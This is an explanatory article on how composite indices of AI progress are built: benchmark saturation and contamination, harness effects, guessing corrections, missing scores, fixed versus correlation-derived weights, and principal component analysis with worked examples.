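# Composite indices of AI progress, and how they hold up when benchmarks saturate or are gamed

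## What a composite index of AI progress is

A composite index of AI progress is a single number that researchers compute from many measurements, by a stated rule, to track how capable AI systems become over time. Most of the measurements are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models (trained systems such as GPT-5 or Claude). Statistical offices have long measured inflation in a similar way, combining many prices into one index because no single price shows the overall rate.

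AI researchers need an index because each benchmark covers a narrow skill and a small range of difficulty. WinoGrande, for example, tests whether a model can use common sense to fill gaps in short sentences, while FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande. Scores are therefore flat in the early years on FrontierMath and in recent years on WinoGrande. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in AI, estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years, and Ho and colleagues write that it is often only several months.

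Missing scores also make models harder to compare. Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table, even after they dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models released years apart may have no benchmark in common, so their raw scores cannot be used to rank them.

### Terms

An *indicator* is any measured series that can go into an index, such as a benchmark score, the computing power used to train a model, or the share of firms that use AI. A *composite index* combines many indicators into one number by a stated rule. A simple example is the plain average of ten benchmark scores.

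The set of benchmarks behind an index is its *battery*. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, had nine evaluations in its battery in November 2026, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal) and HLE-Diamond (1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge). What an index score means depends partly on the battery. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when the company changed its battery in January 2026. The score fell because the tests had become harder, not because any model had become weaker.

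A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling can be below 100% because some benchmarks contain errors. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, the difference between a model at 96% and one at 97% may be due only to luck. The floor can also be above zero, because random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question.

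*Gaming* a benchmark means raising a model's score without raising the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. One form is contamination, in which a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, for example through a web page, and the model scores higher by recalling answers it could not have worked out. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, which make the two leading indices, both treat gaming as a current problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates some models because developers can optimise for certain benchmarks. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Artificial Analysis has moved towards tests with private tasks or answers, and in September 2026 it raised their share of its index from 40% to 45%.

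When a benchmark saturates, the leading models' scores bunch together at the top, so an analyst can see that the benchmark no longer ranks those models. Gaming makes a benchmark's results wrong, and an analyst can't detect this from the scores alone because a gamed score looks the same as a legitimate one.

### Families of indicator

Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of what AI systems can do, but they are only one family of indicator. Four others are common:

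- **Compute**, the computing power available for building and running AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which amounts to a doubling every nine months.
- **Investment**, such as the venture capital that goes into AI companies each year.
- **Adoption**, or how many people and firms use AI, and for what. Biologists, for instance, now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised tools like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, according to Bogaart and colleagues.
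- **Expert forecasts**, for example the probability that a panel gives to some milestone by a certain date.

Compute and investment are inputs to AI development, while benchmark scores and adoption are closer to its results. The two groups need not move together. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that growth in new computing capacity slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold in later years. Capability on Epoch's index, by contrast, has improved faster since late 2024, when developers began to add a reasoning feature to their models. An index that averaged the two series could show a steady trend and hide both changes.

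### Hidden causes and things people care about

Some indices are meant to measure a hidden cause of their indicators. Psychologists who use IQ scores, for example, suppose that people have a general ability that can't be observed directly, and that this ability is one reason why the same person tends to do well on vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles. Such an index is usually called *reflective*, because its indicators reflect the cause.

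Other indices add up things people care about. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations introduced in 1990, combines health, education and income because all three matter. Combining them doesn't require assuming that one hidden quantity produces them. Such an index is called *formative* because its indicators form what it measures.

Correlations between indicators can justify the weights of a reflective index, and the algebra behind this is short. Let $x_j$ be the score on benchmark $j$, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $F$ be the hidden ability, on the same kind of scale. Then write

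$$x_j = \lambda_j F + e_j$$

where $\lambda_j$, the *loading*, is the strength of the link between benchmark and ability, and $e_j$ is everything peculiar to that benchmark. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another and to $F$, the correlation between benchmarks $i$ and $j$ is simply $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. Now suppose that benchmarks 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, benchmarks 1 and 3 at 0.63, and benchmarks 2 and 3 at 0.56. It follows that

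$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.56} = 0.81$$

so the loading of benchmark 1 is 0.9, and the same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for benchmarks 2 and 3. Nobody has observed $F$. The correlations nevertheless show which benchmark follows it most closely, and that benchmark deserves the largest weight.

The same reasoning fails for a formative index. Suppose an analyst wants one number for how far AI has come in the world at large, and combines two benchmark scores with the share of firms that use AI. The benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.9, but adoption correlates with each of them at only 0.1. A standard way to derive weights from correlations is the first principal component, the weighted sum with the largest variance. Here it gives each benchmark a weight of 0.70 and adoption a weight of 0.15. Adoption gets a low weight only because it correlates weakly with the benchmarks. That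 is no reason to count it less if the analyst cares about it as much as about test scores, so she has to choose the weights herself and defend them as a judgement of importance.

The AGI Readiness Index from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, is formative in this sense. It is meant to express how ready the world will be for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) in 2030. Metaculus asked workshop participants to assume that such AI arrives in 2030 and to choose three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before its arrival. The group narrowed the suggestions to eight, and each participant divided ten points among them. In these preliminary results, two questions tied for the most points: one on legislation that would bind developers to safety policies, outside audits and transparency, and one on a public list of AI safety incidents. The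 index is the weighted average of the current forecasts on such questions, on a scale from −100 to 100, and each weight also reflects whether a "yes" would be good or bad news.

Participants wanted questions as independent of one another as possible, since a question that largely repeats another adds little. The designer of a reflective index instead wants benchmarks that correlate, because one that correlates with nothing else in the battery probably measures something other than the common ability. Metaculus also allows weights to be "vibes-based". That is defensible in a formative index, so long as others can dispute the weights, because they only represent somebody's view of what is important.

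Measures of AI capability are usually presented as reflective. Epoch AI likens its index to an IQ test, designed to capture a broad capability that is useful across many tasks. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies that index, say that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, and that they assumed one mainly for simplicity. The reflective claim therefore needs evidence, and strong correlations between scores would not be enough, because scores on unrelated skills would also rise together if developers, with larger budgets each year, worked on all of them at once.

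### From a dashboard to a single number

The first well-known "index" of AI progress, the AI Index, was a dashboard rather than a composite index. A group based at Stanford University launched it in 2017. It tracked at least 18 separate series, including published papers, course enrolment, start-ups, job openings and media mentions, together with assessments of how close AI had come to human performance in areas such as speech recognition and computer vision. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* compared it to gross domestic product and the S&P 500, which are single numbers. The number of active AI start-ups had grown 14-fold since 2000 and venture capital investment sixfold, while academic publishing on AI had grown ninefold in twenty years. The dashboard had no rule for combining these figures into one measure of AI's growth, so readers had to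 weigh them themselves.

By 2020, researchers who forecast AI progress had begun to treat aggregation as a problem in its own right. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer open questions, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then give ratings. Fifteen of the 32 invited experts took part, and twelve of them rated research questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. "How do we aggregate and report metrics?" received the highest feasibility rating of any question, 4.31. The next question scored 4.29, and a gap of 0.02 means nothing when eight experts rated the first question and seven the second, although the paper describes the lead as relatively large. "How do we best evaluate overall AI progress?" received only 3.00 for feasibility. The experts evidently thought it easier to combine measurements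 than to know whether the combination measures progress.

Only two of the experts scored item response theory, the branch of test theory that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together, and both rated its importance 3. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspected that many participants had not understood the term, which the researchers had shortened from a longer description. The research question on how to develop a broader discipline for measuring AI progress, similar to psychometrics, tied for the lowest importance score, 3.00. Yet "aggregating into metrics for human comparison" scored 4.20 and ranked among the most important methods, which suggests that the wording strongly affected the ratings. With so few raters, the study is better evidence of how unfamiliar these methods were in 2020 than of how useful they are.

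Item response theory has since become the basis of one of the two main capability indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes by placing AI models and 41 benchmarks on one scale. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, passing the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 169.

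Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations with weights the company fixes in advance. It revises the set of evaluations so often that no benchmark from the September 2025 version remained in its original form in November 2026.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) combines 42 indicators into a score for the level of AI activity, development and impact in each of 36 countries. Country rankings like this one don't measure what AI systems can do.

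Epoch AI's index fits the distinction between reflective and formative more clearly than Artificial Analysis's does. Epoch AI's is reflective, because it uses the scores themselves to estimate how strongly each benchmark reflects a common ability. Artificial Analysis gives knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks a quarter of the weight each, which looks like a formative judgement of what matters, although it describes the result as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence". Changing the benchmarks in a formative index changes what it measures, but a reflective index can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one and keep its meaning, provided that both depend on the same ability and enough models have been tested on both to connect their scales.

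The meaning of a composite index depends on where its weights come from. They may reflect someone's priorities, or they may be derived from correlations between benchmarks, from how well the benchmarks predict some outside quantity, or from a model of how ability produces scores. Each source supports a different interpretation of the index. The interpretation also depends on whether developers have optimised for the benchmarks in the index. A five-point rise can come from greater ability or from training aimed at those benchmarks, and readers cannot tell which from the index value alone.

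## Choosing, scaling and weighting the indicators

An index starts as a table with a row for each model or date and a column for each indicator. Before choosing weights, the analyst has to decide what to include in the table, how to make the columns comparable and how to handle missing values, and all of these decisions affect the index.

### Rows and columns

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers indices that compare countries, but most of its advice also applies to AI models. It recommends defining what the index measures before choosing input or output indicators to match. An index of what AI systems can do would therefore leave out investment, which is an input.

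Convenience also affects the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI began its own testing with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and MATH Level 5 because they were easy to run, widely used and not yet saturated. Index developers can also select individual questions within a benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company uses only 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2. It removed the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. A model that solved only those 30 would score 43% on the full set and 0% on the subset.

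An index also needs a rule for which models to include. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started with a snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard containing 548 configurations, each of them one model at one reasoning or effort setting. Zhu kept benchmarks with scores for at least 60 models, then kept configurations with scores on at least eight of the 13 remaining benchmarks. Zhu also dropped one benchmark that tested images, which left 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. Zhu fixed the rule before looking at any scores, so it could not be chosen to favour a particular result. But 421 configurations contain less information than 421 separate models would, because one model at three effort settings produces three similar sets of scores.

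For indicators such as compute or adoption, each row in the dataset is a date. Ten years of quarterly data give only 40 rows, and neighbouring rows are nearly the same.

### The conditions of the test

A benchmark score depends on how the test was run as well as on the model. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A model plays them through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game, returns its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and keeps only the notes a model writes. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

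Astra's score on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. Reasoning effort made very little difference on the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best Standard result. The same two features had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

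Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but they belong in separate columns. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which was a Standard score. If an index gave this benchmark a tenth of the total weight, the choice of harness alone would change Astra's index score by 3.7 points.

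Smaller differences in set-up also affect scores. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to evaluation settings.

### Putting scores on one scale

Guessing inflates scores on multiple-choice tests, so the first adjustment is often to subtract it. If $s$ is the raw score and $c$ is the score expected from random guessing, the corrected score is

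$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies this formula question by question because the number of options varies. *FactoryBench* (2026), which covers industrial machines, uses it to combine different question formats. A raw score of 50% becomes 0 on true-or-false items and 0.33 on items with four options.

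Scores corrected for guessing can be negative. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%, because it often failed to present its answer in the required format. Its corrected score is −0.13, which reflects its formatting errors more than its knowledge of science.

Indicators measured in different units need a common scale. Usually, each indicator is standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A model at 70% on a test with mean 50 and standard deviation 20 gets a score of 1, and so does a model with 1,400 points on a scale with mean 1,200 and standard deviation 200. If every question in a benchmark has the same number of options, correcting for guessing first makes no difference, because the correction only shifts and stretches the scale, and standardising cancels both.

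A standardised score depends on which models are in the table. Adding ten strong models raises the mean and lowers every older model's score, so an index meant to run for years should keep using the mean and standard deviation of a fixed reference group. Standardising also magnifies small differences. If scores on a nearly saturated benchmark have a standard deviation of one percentage point, one point there counts as much as 20 points on the test above.

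A second transformation, the logit, gives more weight to gains near the ceiling, where each percentage point is harder to win. It replaces a score $p$ with $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 on this scale, while a rise from 95% to 99%, which removes four-fifths of the remaining errors, adds 1.65. But the logit also magnifies the effect of luck near the ceiling. On a test of 200 questions, going from 198 correct answers to 199 adds 0.70. Scores of 0% and 100% have no finite logit, so the analyst has to adjust them first.

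Elo ratings, which come from chess, already use a scale of this kind. They are estimated from contests between pairs, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Artificial Analysis uses them for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in which judges compare two models' submissions, and converts them with

$$\frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The reference model has a rating of 1,000 and therefore gets 0.25. The range of 2,000 points is a choice, and halving it would double the effect of every difference in rating.

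### Missing scores

Most tables of AI scores have gaps, and *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) attributes many of them to the cost of running large models on large benchmarks. Developers can also leave out unfavorable results.

Averaging whatever scores are available can put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A scores 90 and 80 on two easy tests and nobody runs it on a third, hard one. Model B scores 92, 85 and 20 on the three. B is better on both shared tests, yet its average is 66 and A's is 85.

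One remedy is to use only complete rows. Zhu did this, which cut the table from 421 configurations to 96. The OECD handbook warns that deletion gives unbiased results only if the deleted rows are a random sample of the whole. Zhu's were not, because the benchmarks with the fewest scores had been run mainly on leading models. Zhu therefore limits the conclusions to models like the 96 that remained.

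The other remedy is to estimate the missing scores, for instance from the model's results on similar tests. This keeps more rows, but a single estimate looks as certain as a measurement, so the handbook recommends using several plausible values for each gap. There is little agreement on the details. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), which concerns comparisons of statistical methods, found no guidance on missing results. It considered four ways of filling them in, including using the score of a random prediction. Researchers who try all four and report the one they like can favour their own method.

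Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule to models that can't process images. It gives them only the text of the 272 HLE-Diamond questions that include images, but marks them on all 1,000 questions. That makes sense if the index is meant to penalise a model for lacking vision, but less sense if it is meant to measure reasoning.

### Why many weak indicators can make a strong index

Averaging helps because the peculiarities of individual indicators partly cancel out. Take $k$ standardised indicators that share one cause $F$, and suppose that each pair correlates at $r$. In the notation of the previous section, every loading is then $\sqrt{r}$, and the part of each indicator that $F$ doesn't explain has variance $1-r$. If those parts are independent of one another, averaging divides their variance by $k$, so the mean has variance $r+(1-r)/k$. Its covariance with $F$ is still $\sqrt{r}$.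 The squared correlation between the mean and the cause is therefore

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)/k}=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Psychologists know this quantity as the standardised form of Cronbach's alpha. The table gives it for three cases.

| Indicators ($k$) | Correlation of each pair ($r$) | Squared correlation of the mean with the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

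With $r=0.1$, a single indicator shares only 10% of its variance with the cause, but the mean of 20 such indicators shares 69%.

The last row uses the average correlation that Zhu found among 12 benchmarks. With that correlation, one benchmark would give 0.79 and three would give 0.92, so the remaining nine add little. Benchmark scores usually correlate strongly across models, so large groups of weak indicators occur mainly in mixed sets, such as those combining investment, adoption and compute. The assumption of a single cause is also hardest to defend for these sets, because low correlations are what one would expect if no such cause existed.

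The result also requires the indicators' errors to be independent. Suppose that half of the correlation of 0.1 comes from the cause and half from an error that all the indicators share. The mean of 20 indicators then has a squared correlation of 0.34 with the cause, but the formula still gives 0.69. Adding more indicators cannot raise the true figure above 0.5. A shared error could come from a harness that suits some models better than others, or from gaming that raises many scores at once.

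### Series that rise together

Two series that both grow over time will correlate even if they are unrelated. For example, investment and adoption might both start at 100. Investment grows by 30% one year and 10% the next, and keeps alternating. Adoption grows by 10% a year for two years, then by 30% a year for two years, and repeats that pattern. After eight years both reach 418. Their levels correlate at 0.98, but the correlation between their yearly growth rates is zero.

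Five such series would give a value above 0.99 in the formula even if they shared only a tendency to rise over time. An analyst might conclude from that value that she had measured a common cause almost perfectly, so she should calculate correlations from growth rates as well as from levels. If the correlation disappears in the growth rates, the correlation in levels was poor evidence of a link.

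Growth rates, however, remove the long-run rise that an index of progress is supposed to show, and measurement error makes up a larger share of what remains. It is reasonable to use growth rates to test whether the series belong together, and levels to report how much they have risen.

The same problem arises when the rows are models, because newer models tend to score higher on everything. To correct for this, Zhu estimated how each benchmark's scores rise with release date, removed that trend, and analysed the remainder. Zhu cautions that the trend also contains real progress.

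### Fixed and equal weights

The simplest way to weight indicators is to fix the weights in advance. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, current in November 2026, has ten components from nine evaluations because it counts AA-Omniscience twice.

| Category | Component | What it tests | Share of index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects with many source files | 15% |
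| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks in a computer terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research tasks in a computer terminal | 15% |
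| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Factual questions | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers to the same questions | 5% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

These shares apply to unstandardised scores, so they differ from weights in the sense used here. If two components each have a 10% share, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first and 5 on the second, a rise of one standard deviation adds 2 points to the index through the first component and 0.5 through the second. The first component, on which models differ more, therefore has four times the weight.

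Most composite indicators use equal weights, according to the OECD handbook. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* gives the example of Oxford Insights, which weights every indicator equally in its ranking of governments' readiness for AI. Equal weights are still a judgement, even though they look neutral, and the share each area gets depends on how many components it is divided into. If Artificial Analysis weighted its ten components equally, knowledge work and general tasks would count for 30% each, and coding and science for 20% each, only because the first two have three components and the others have two.

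Overlap between indicators has a similar effect, because two indicators that measure the same thing give it their combined weight. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both require work in a terminal, through the same harness, and together make up a quarter of the index. The handbook advises against reducing the weight of two indicators just because they correlate. Its example is the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which correlated at 0.88 but may still measure distinct aspects of technology adoption.

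Fixed weights can also be based on how often real tasks require each capability. According to *Capability Indexes Methodology*, Artificial Analysis weights its indices for particular professions this way. In the finance and accounting index, for example, office projects like those in AA-Briefcase get 30% of the weight and business knowledge gets 25%.

In any weighted average, strengths offset weaknesses. Ten extra points on FrontierCode make up for 15 lost on HLE-Diamond, whatever the model's score on either. The handbook concludes that such weights are exchange rates between indicators, even though people usually choose them to reflect importance. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports that Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general tasks, for an overall score of 26.0. A model with 26 in every category would have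 about the same overall score, although a laboratory would find the two very different.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalizes uneven results. Mistral Large 4 would get 23.7. Ten more points in science would raise that by 3.6, and ten more in knowledge work by only 1.3, whereas the ordinary average would rise by 2.5 in either case. A high score in one category can still partly offset a low score in another, but a zero in any category makes the whole index zero. When strength in one quality should never make up for the lack of another, the handbook recommends methods that compare items on each indicator separately and use only their order.

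Since no weighting is objectively correct, the handbook also recommends recalculating an index under other plausible choices and publishing the range. If one category counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Mistral Large 4 would score from 23.4, if science had the largest weight, to 29.0, if knowledge work did.

The weights affect the overall ranking less when the indicators are strongly correlated. Suppose an analyst averages 12 indicators, then gives six of them zero weight and averages the rest. If each pair of indicators correlates at 0.79, the two versions of the index correlate at 0.99. If each pair correlates at 0.1, the two versions correlate at only 0.84. Disputes about weights therefore matter most for mixed sets of indicators. For benchmarks, they matter mainly when two models are so close that a small change can reverse their order.

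## Principal components: weights from the correlations

An analyst who has no view on how much each indicator matters can derive the weights from the correlations between the indicators. The usual method is principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to indicators that correlate strongly with many others.

### From correlations to weights

The analyst first standardises the $k$ indicators and arranges their correlations in a square table $R$, with a row and a column for each indicator and ones on the diagonal. An index with weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ is the sum $y=\sum_j w_j x_j$, and its variance is

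$$w'Rw=\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j r_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between indicators $i$ and $j$. The method looks for the weights that make this variance as large as possible. An index with a large variance spreads the models widely, which happens when the indicators with the largest weights rise and fall together. Doubling every weight would quadruple the variance without changing any model's rank, so the squared weights have to add up to 1.

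To find the maximum, differentiate $w'Rw-\lambda(w'w-1)$ with respect to $w$ and set the result to zero. This gives

$$Rw=\lambda w$$

A vector $w$ that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of $R$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by $w'$ gives $w'Rw=\lambda$, so the eigenvalue is the variance of the index. The first principal component uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Both $w$ and $-w$ solve the equation, so the analyst picks the sign that makes the index rise with better scores.

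For a single indicator, the equation is $w_j=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i r_{ij}w_i$. A benchmark therefore gets a high weight if it correlates with other benchmarks that have high weights.

The table $R$ has $k$ eigenvalues, which add up to $k$, the total variance of the standardised indicators. Dividing the first eigenvalue by $k$ gives the first component's share of variance. Each later component is the index with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier ones. An indicator's loading on a component is its correlation with that component, which equals $w_j\sqrt{\lambda}$.

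### Three benchmarks by hand

Suppose that two coding tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.3 with a third test, of factual knowledge. The coding tests are interchangeable, so they must have the same weight $a$. If the knowledge test has weight $b$, then $Rw=\lambda w$ becomes

$$1.8a+0.3b=\lambda a,\qquad 0.6a+b=\lambda b$$

Eliminating $a$ and $b$ leaves $\lambda^2-2.8\lambda+1.62=0$. The larger root is 1.98, so the first component explains 66% of the variance. Substituting 1.98 into the first equation gives $b=0.61a$. Because the squared weights sum to 1, the weights are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.40. The loadings are 0.91, 0.91 and 0.56.

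A model scores 1.30 on this index if it is one standard deviation above average on both coding tests and average on knowledge. A model that is two standard deviations above average on knowledge and average on both coding tests scores only 0.79.

The other two eigenvalues are 0.82 and 0.20. The component with 0.82 mostly contrasts the knowledge test with the coding tests, and the one with 0.20 is the difference between the two coding tests.

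### Components and common factors

A principal component is a weighted sum of observed scores, so analysts can compute it exactly. A common factor, such as the ability $F$ introduced earlier, is a hidden variable that would explain the correlations, and analysts can only estimate it. The two can give quite different loadings. The knowledge test's loading on the component was 0.56, but the method used earlier to recover loadings from three correlations gives it a factor loading of 0.34 and gives each coding test 0.89.

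The gap arises because the component includes the knowledge test itself, along with the variance that test shares with no other indicator. Zhu prefers factor analysis to components because a study of whether benchmarks measure a shared capability should separate shared variance from the rest. With dozens of indicators, the difference usually shrinks because each one contributes little to the sum.

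If a single ability produces the three correlations, its squared correlation with the first component is 0.84, compared with 0.78 for the plain mean of the three tests and 0.89 for the best possible weighted sum. The best sum gives the knowledge test about a twelfth of the weight of each coding test, because the ability is mostly coding and the knowledge test measures it poorly.

### Near-copies of a test

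Principal components give more weight to tests that overlap with others. The table below shows how the example changes when developers publish more tests of one skill. Tests of the same skill always correlate at 0.8, and tests of different skills at 0.3.

| Battery | Weight of each coding test | Weight of each knowledge test | Coding's share of all weights | Coding's share under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
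| 2 coding, 1 knowledge | 0.65 | 0.40 | 77% | 67% |
| 3 coding, 1 knowledge | 0.55 | 0.28 | 85% | 75% |
| 5 coding, 1 knowledge | 0.44 | 0.20 | 92% | 83% |
| 2 coding, 3 knowledge | 0.36 | 0.50 | 33% | 40% |

Equal weights also favour the skill with more tests, but the first component favours it more. Adding two knowledge tests to the original battery cuts coding's share from 77% to 33%, although no model has changed and neither skill has become more important. The weights partly reflect which tests are easy to write or popular with researchers.

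This is a fault in a formative index, because the number of tests of a skill doesn't indicate how important the skill is. In a reflective index, tests that agree closely may deserve more weight if they agree because of the ability the index is meant to measure. But they may also agree because they use the same question format or harness, and the correlations alone can't separate these explanations.

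Averaging the tests of each skill before combining the skills removes most of the problem. If there are only two averages and they are positively correlated, the first component weights them equally, at 0.71 each, however many tests went into each. But somebody has to decide which tests belong together, so the weights no longer come from the data alone.

### How many components to keep

Every table of correlations yields as many components as it has indicators, including a table made from random numbers. Analysts therefore need a rule for deciding which components reflect real structure. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the data with noise:

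1. Generate many tables of unrelated random numbers, with as many rows and columns as the real one.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of each random table's correlations and sort them by size.
3. For each position in the order, find the value that only 5% of the random tables exceed.
4. Keep the real components, starting with the first, for as long as their eigenvalues are above these values.

In Zhu's table of 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, against 1.79 for random data. The second was 0.91, below the random value of 1.57, so Zhu kept one component.

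An older rule, which Henry Kaiser published in 1960, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single standardised indicator. It performs badly on small tables. With 20 unrelated indicators and 20 rows, about eight of the 20 eigenvalues would be above 1 under large-sample theory, and the largest would be about 4, so a component made entirely of noise would account for about a fifth of the total variance.

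The number of components that pass can be smaller than the number of skills in the battery. In the example with three benchmarks, the second component would not pass, with an eigenvalue of 0.82, even though the knowledge test correlates with coding at only 0.3. A skill usually needs several tests to produce its own component, so a battery with one test of each minor skill will tend to look one-dimensional.

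### Weak correlations and short series

Sampling error also distorts the weights. The correlations are estimated from a limited number of rows, and the method picks the combination of indicators that varies most in that sample. *PCA in High Dimensions*, a review of the theory, reports that when there are about as many indicators as rows, the largest eigenvalues come out too high and the estimated weights do not converge to the true ones.

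The size of the error depends on two quantities. One is $\gamma=k/n$, the number of indicators divided by the number of rows. The other is $\ell$, the true leading eigenvalue divided by the common value of the remaining ones. If every pair of indicators correlates at $r$, then

$$\ell=\frac{1+(k-1)r}{1-r}$$

The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are at right angles. As the table grows with $\gamma$ fixed, it approaches

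$$\cos^2\theta=\frac{1-\gamma/(\ell-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(\ell-1)}\quad\text{if }\ell>1+\sqrt{\gamma}$$

and 0 if $\ell$ is at or below that threshold. Under the threshold, the estimated weights contain essentially no information about the true ones.

In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved where the threshold lies for normally distributed complex data, and conjectured that it is the same for real data. *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (Paul, 2007) analyses normally distributed real data. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) gives the formula above, with a proof that doesn't require a normal distribution and holds for any positive $\gamma$. According to *Asymptotics of eigenstructure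 of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models* (Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues, 2018), standardising the data first leaves such limits unchanged.

Suppose 20 indicators, measured on 20 dates, share one cause that makes each pair correlate at 0.05. The true leading eigenvalue is 1.95 and the others are 0.95, so $\ell=2.05$, barely above the threshold of 2 for $\gamma=1$. The squared cosine between the estimated and true first components is 0.05. The estimated component would explain about 19% of the variance, which is roughly twice its true share and no higher than it would be if the 20 series were unrelated.

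The next table compares the estimated component with the plain mean in this case and four others. The last row uses the size and average correlation of Zhu's table.

| Indicators | Correlation of each pair | Rows | Squared cosine of estimated and true weights | Squared correlation of component with cause | Squared correlation of mean with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
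| 20 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the mean shares half of its variance with the cause, while the component shares only a twentieth. Even with ten times as many dates, the component does slightly worse than the mean. But sampling error in the weights is negligible for a table of benchmark scores like Zhu's.

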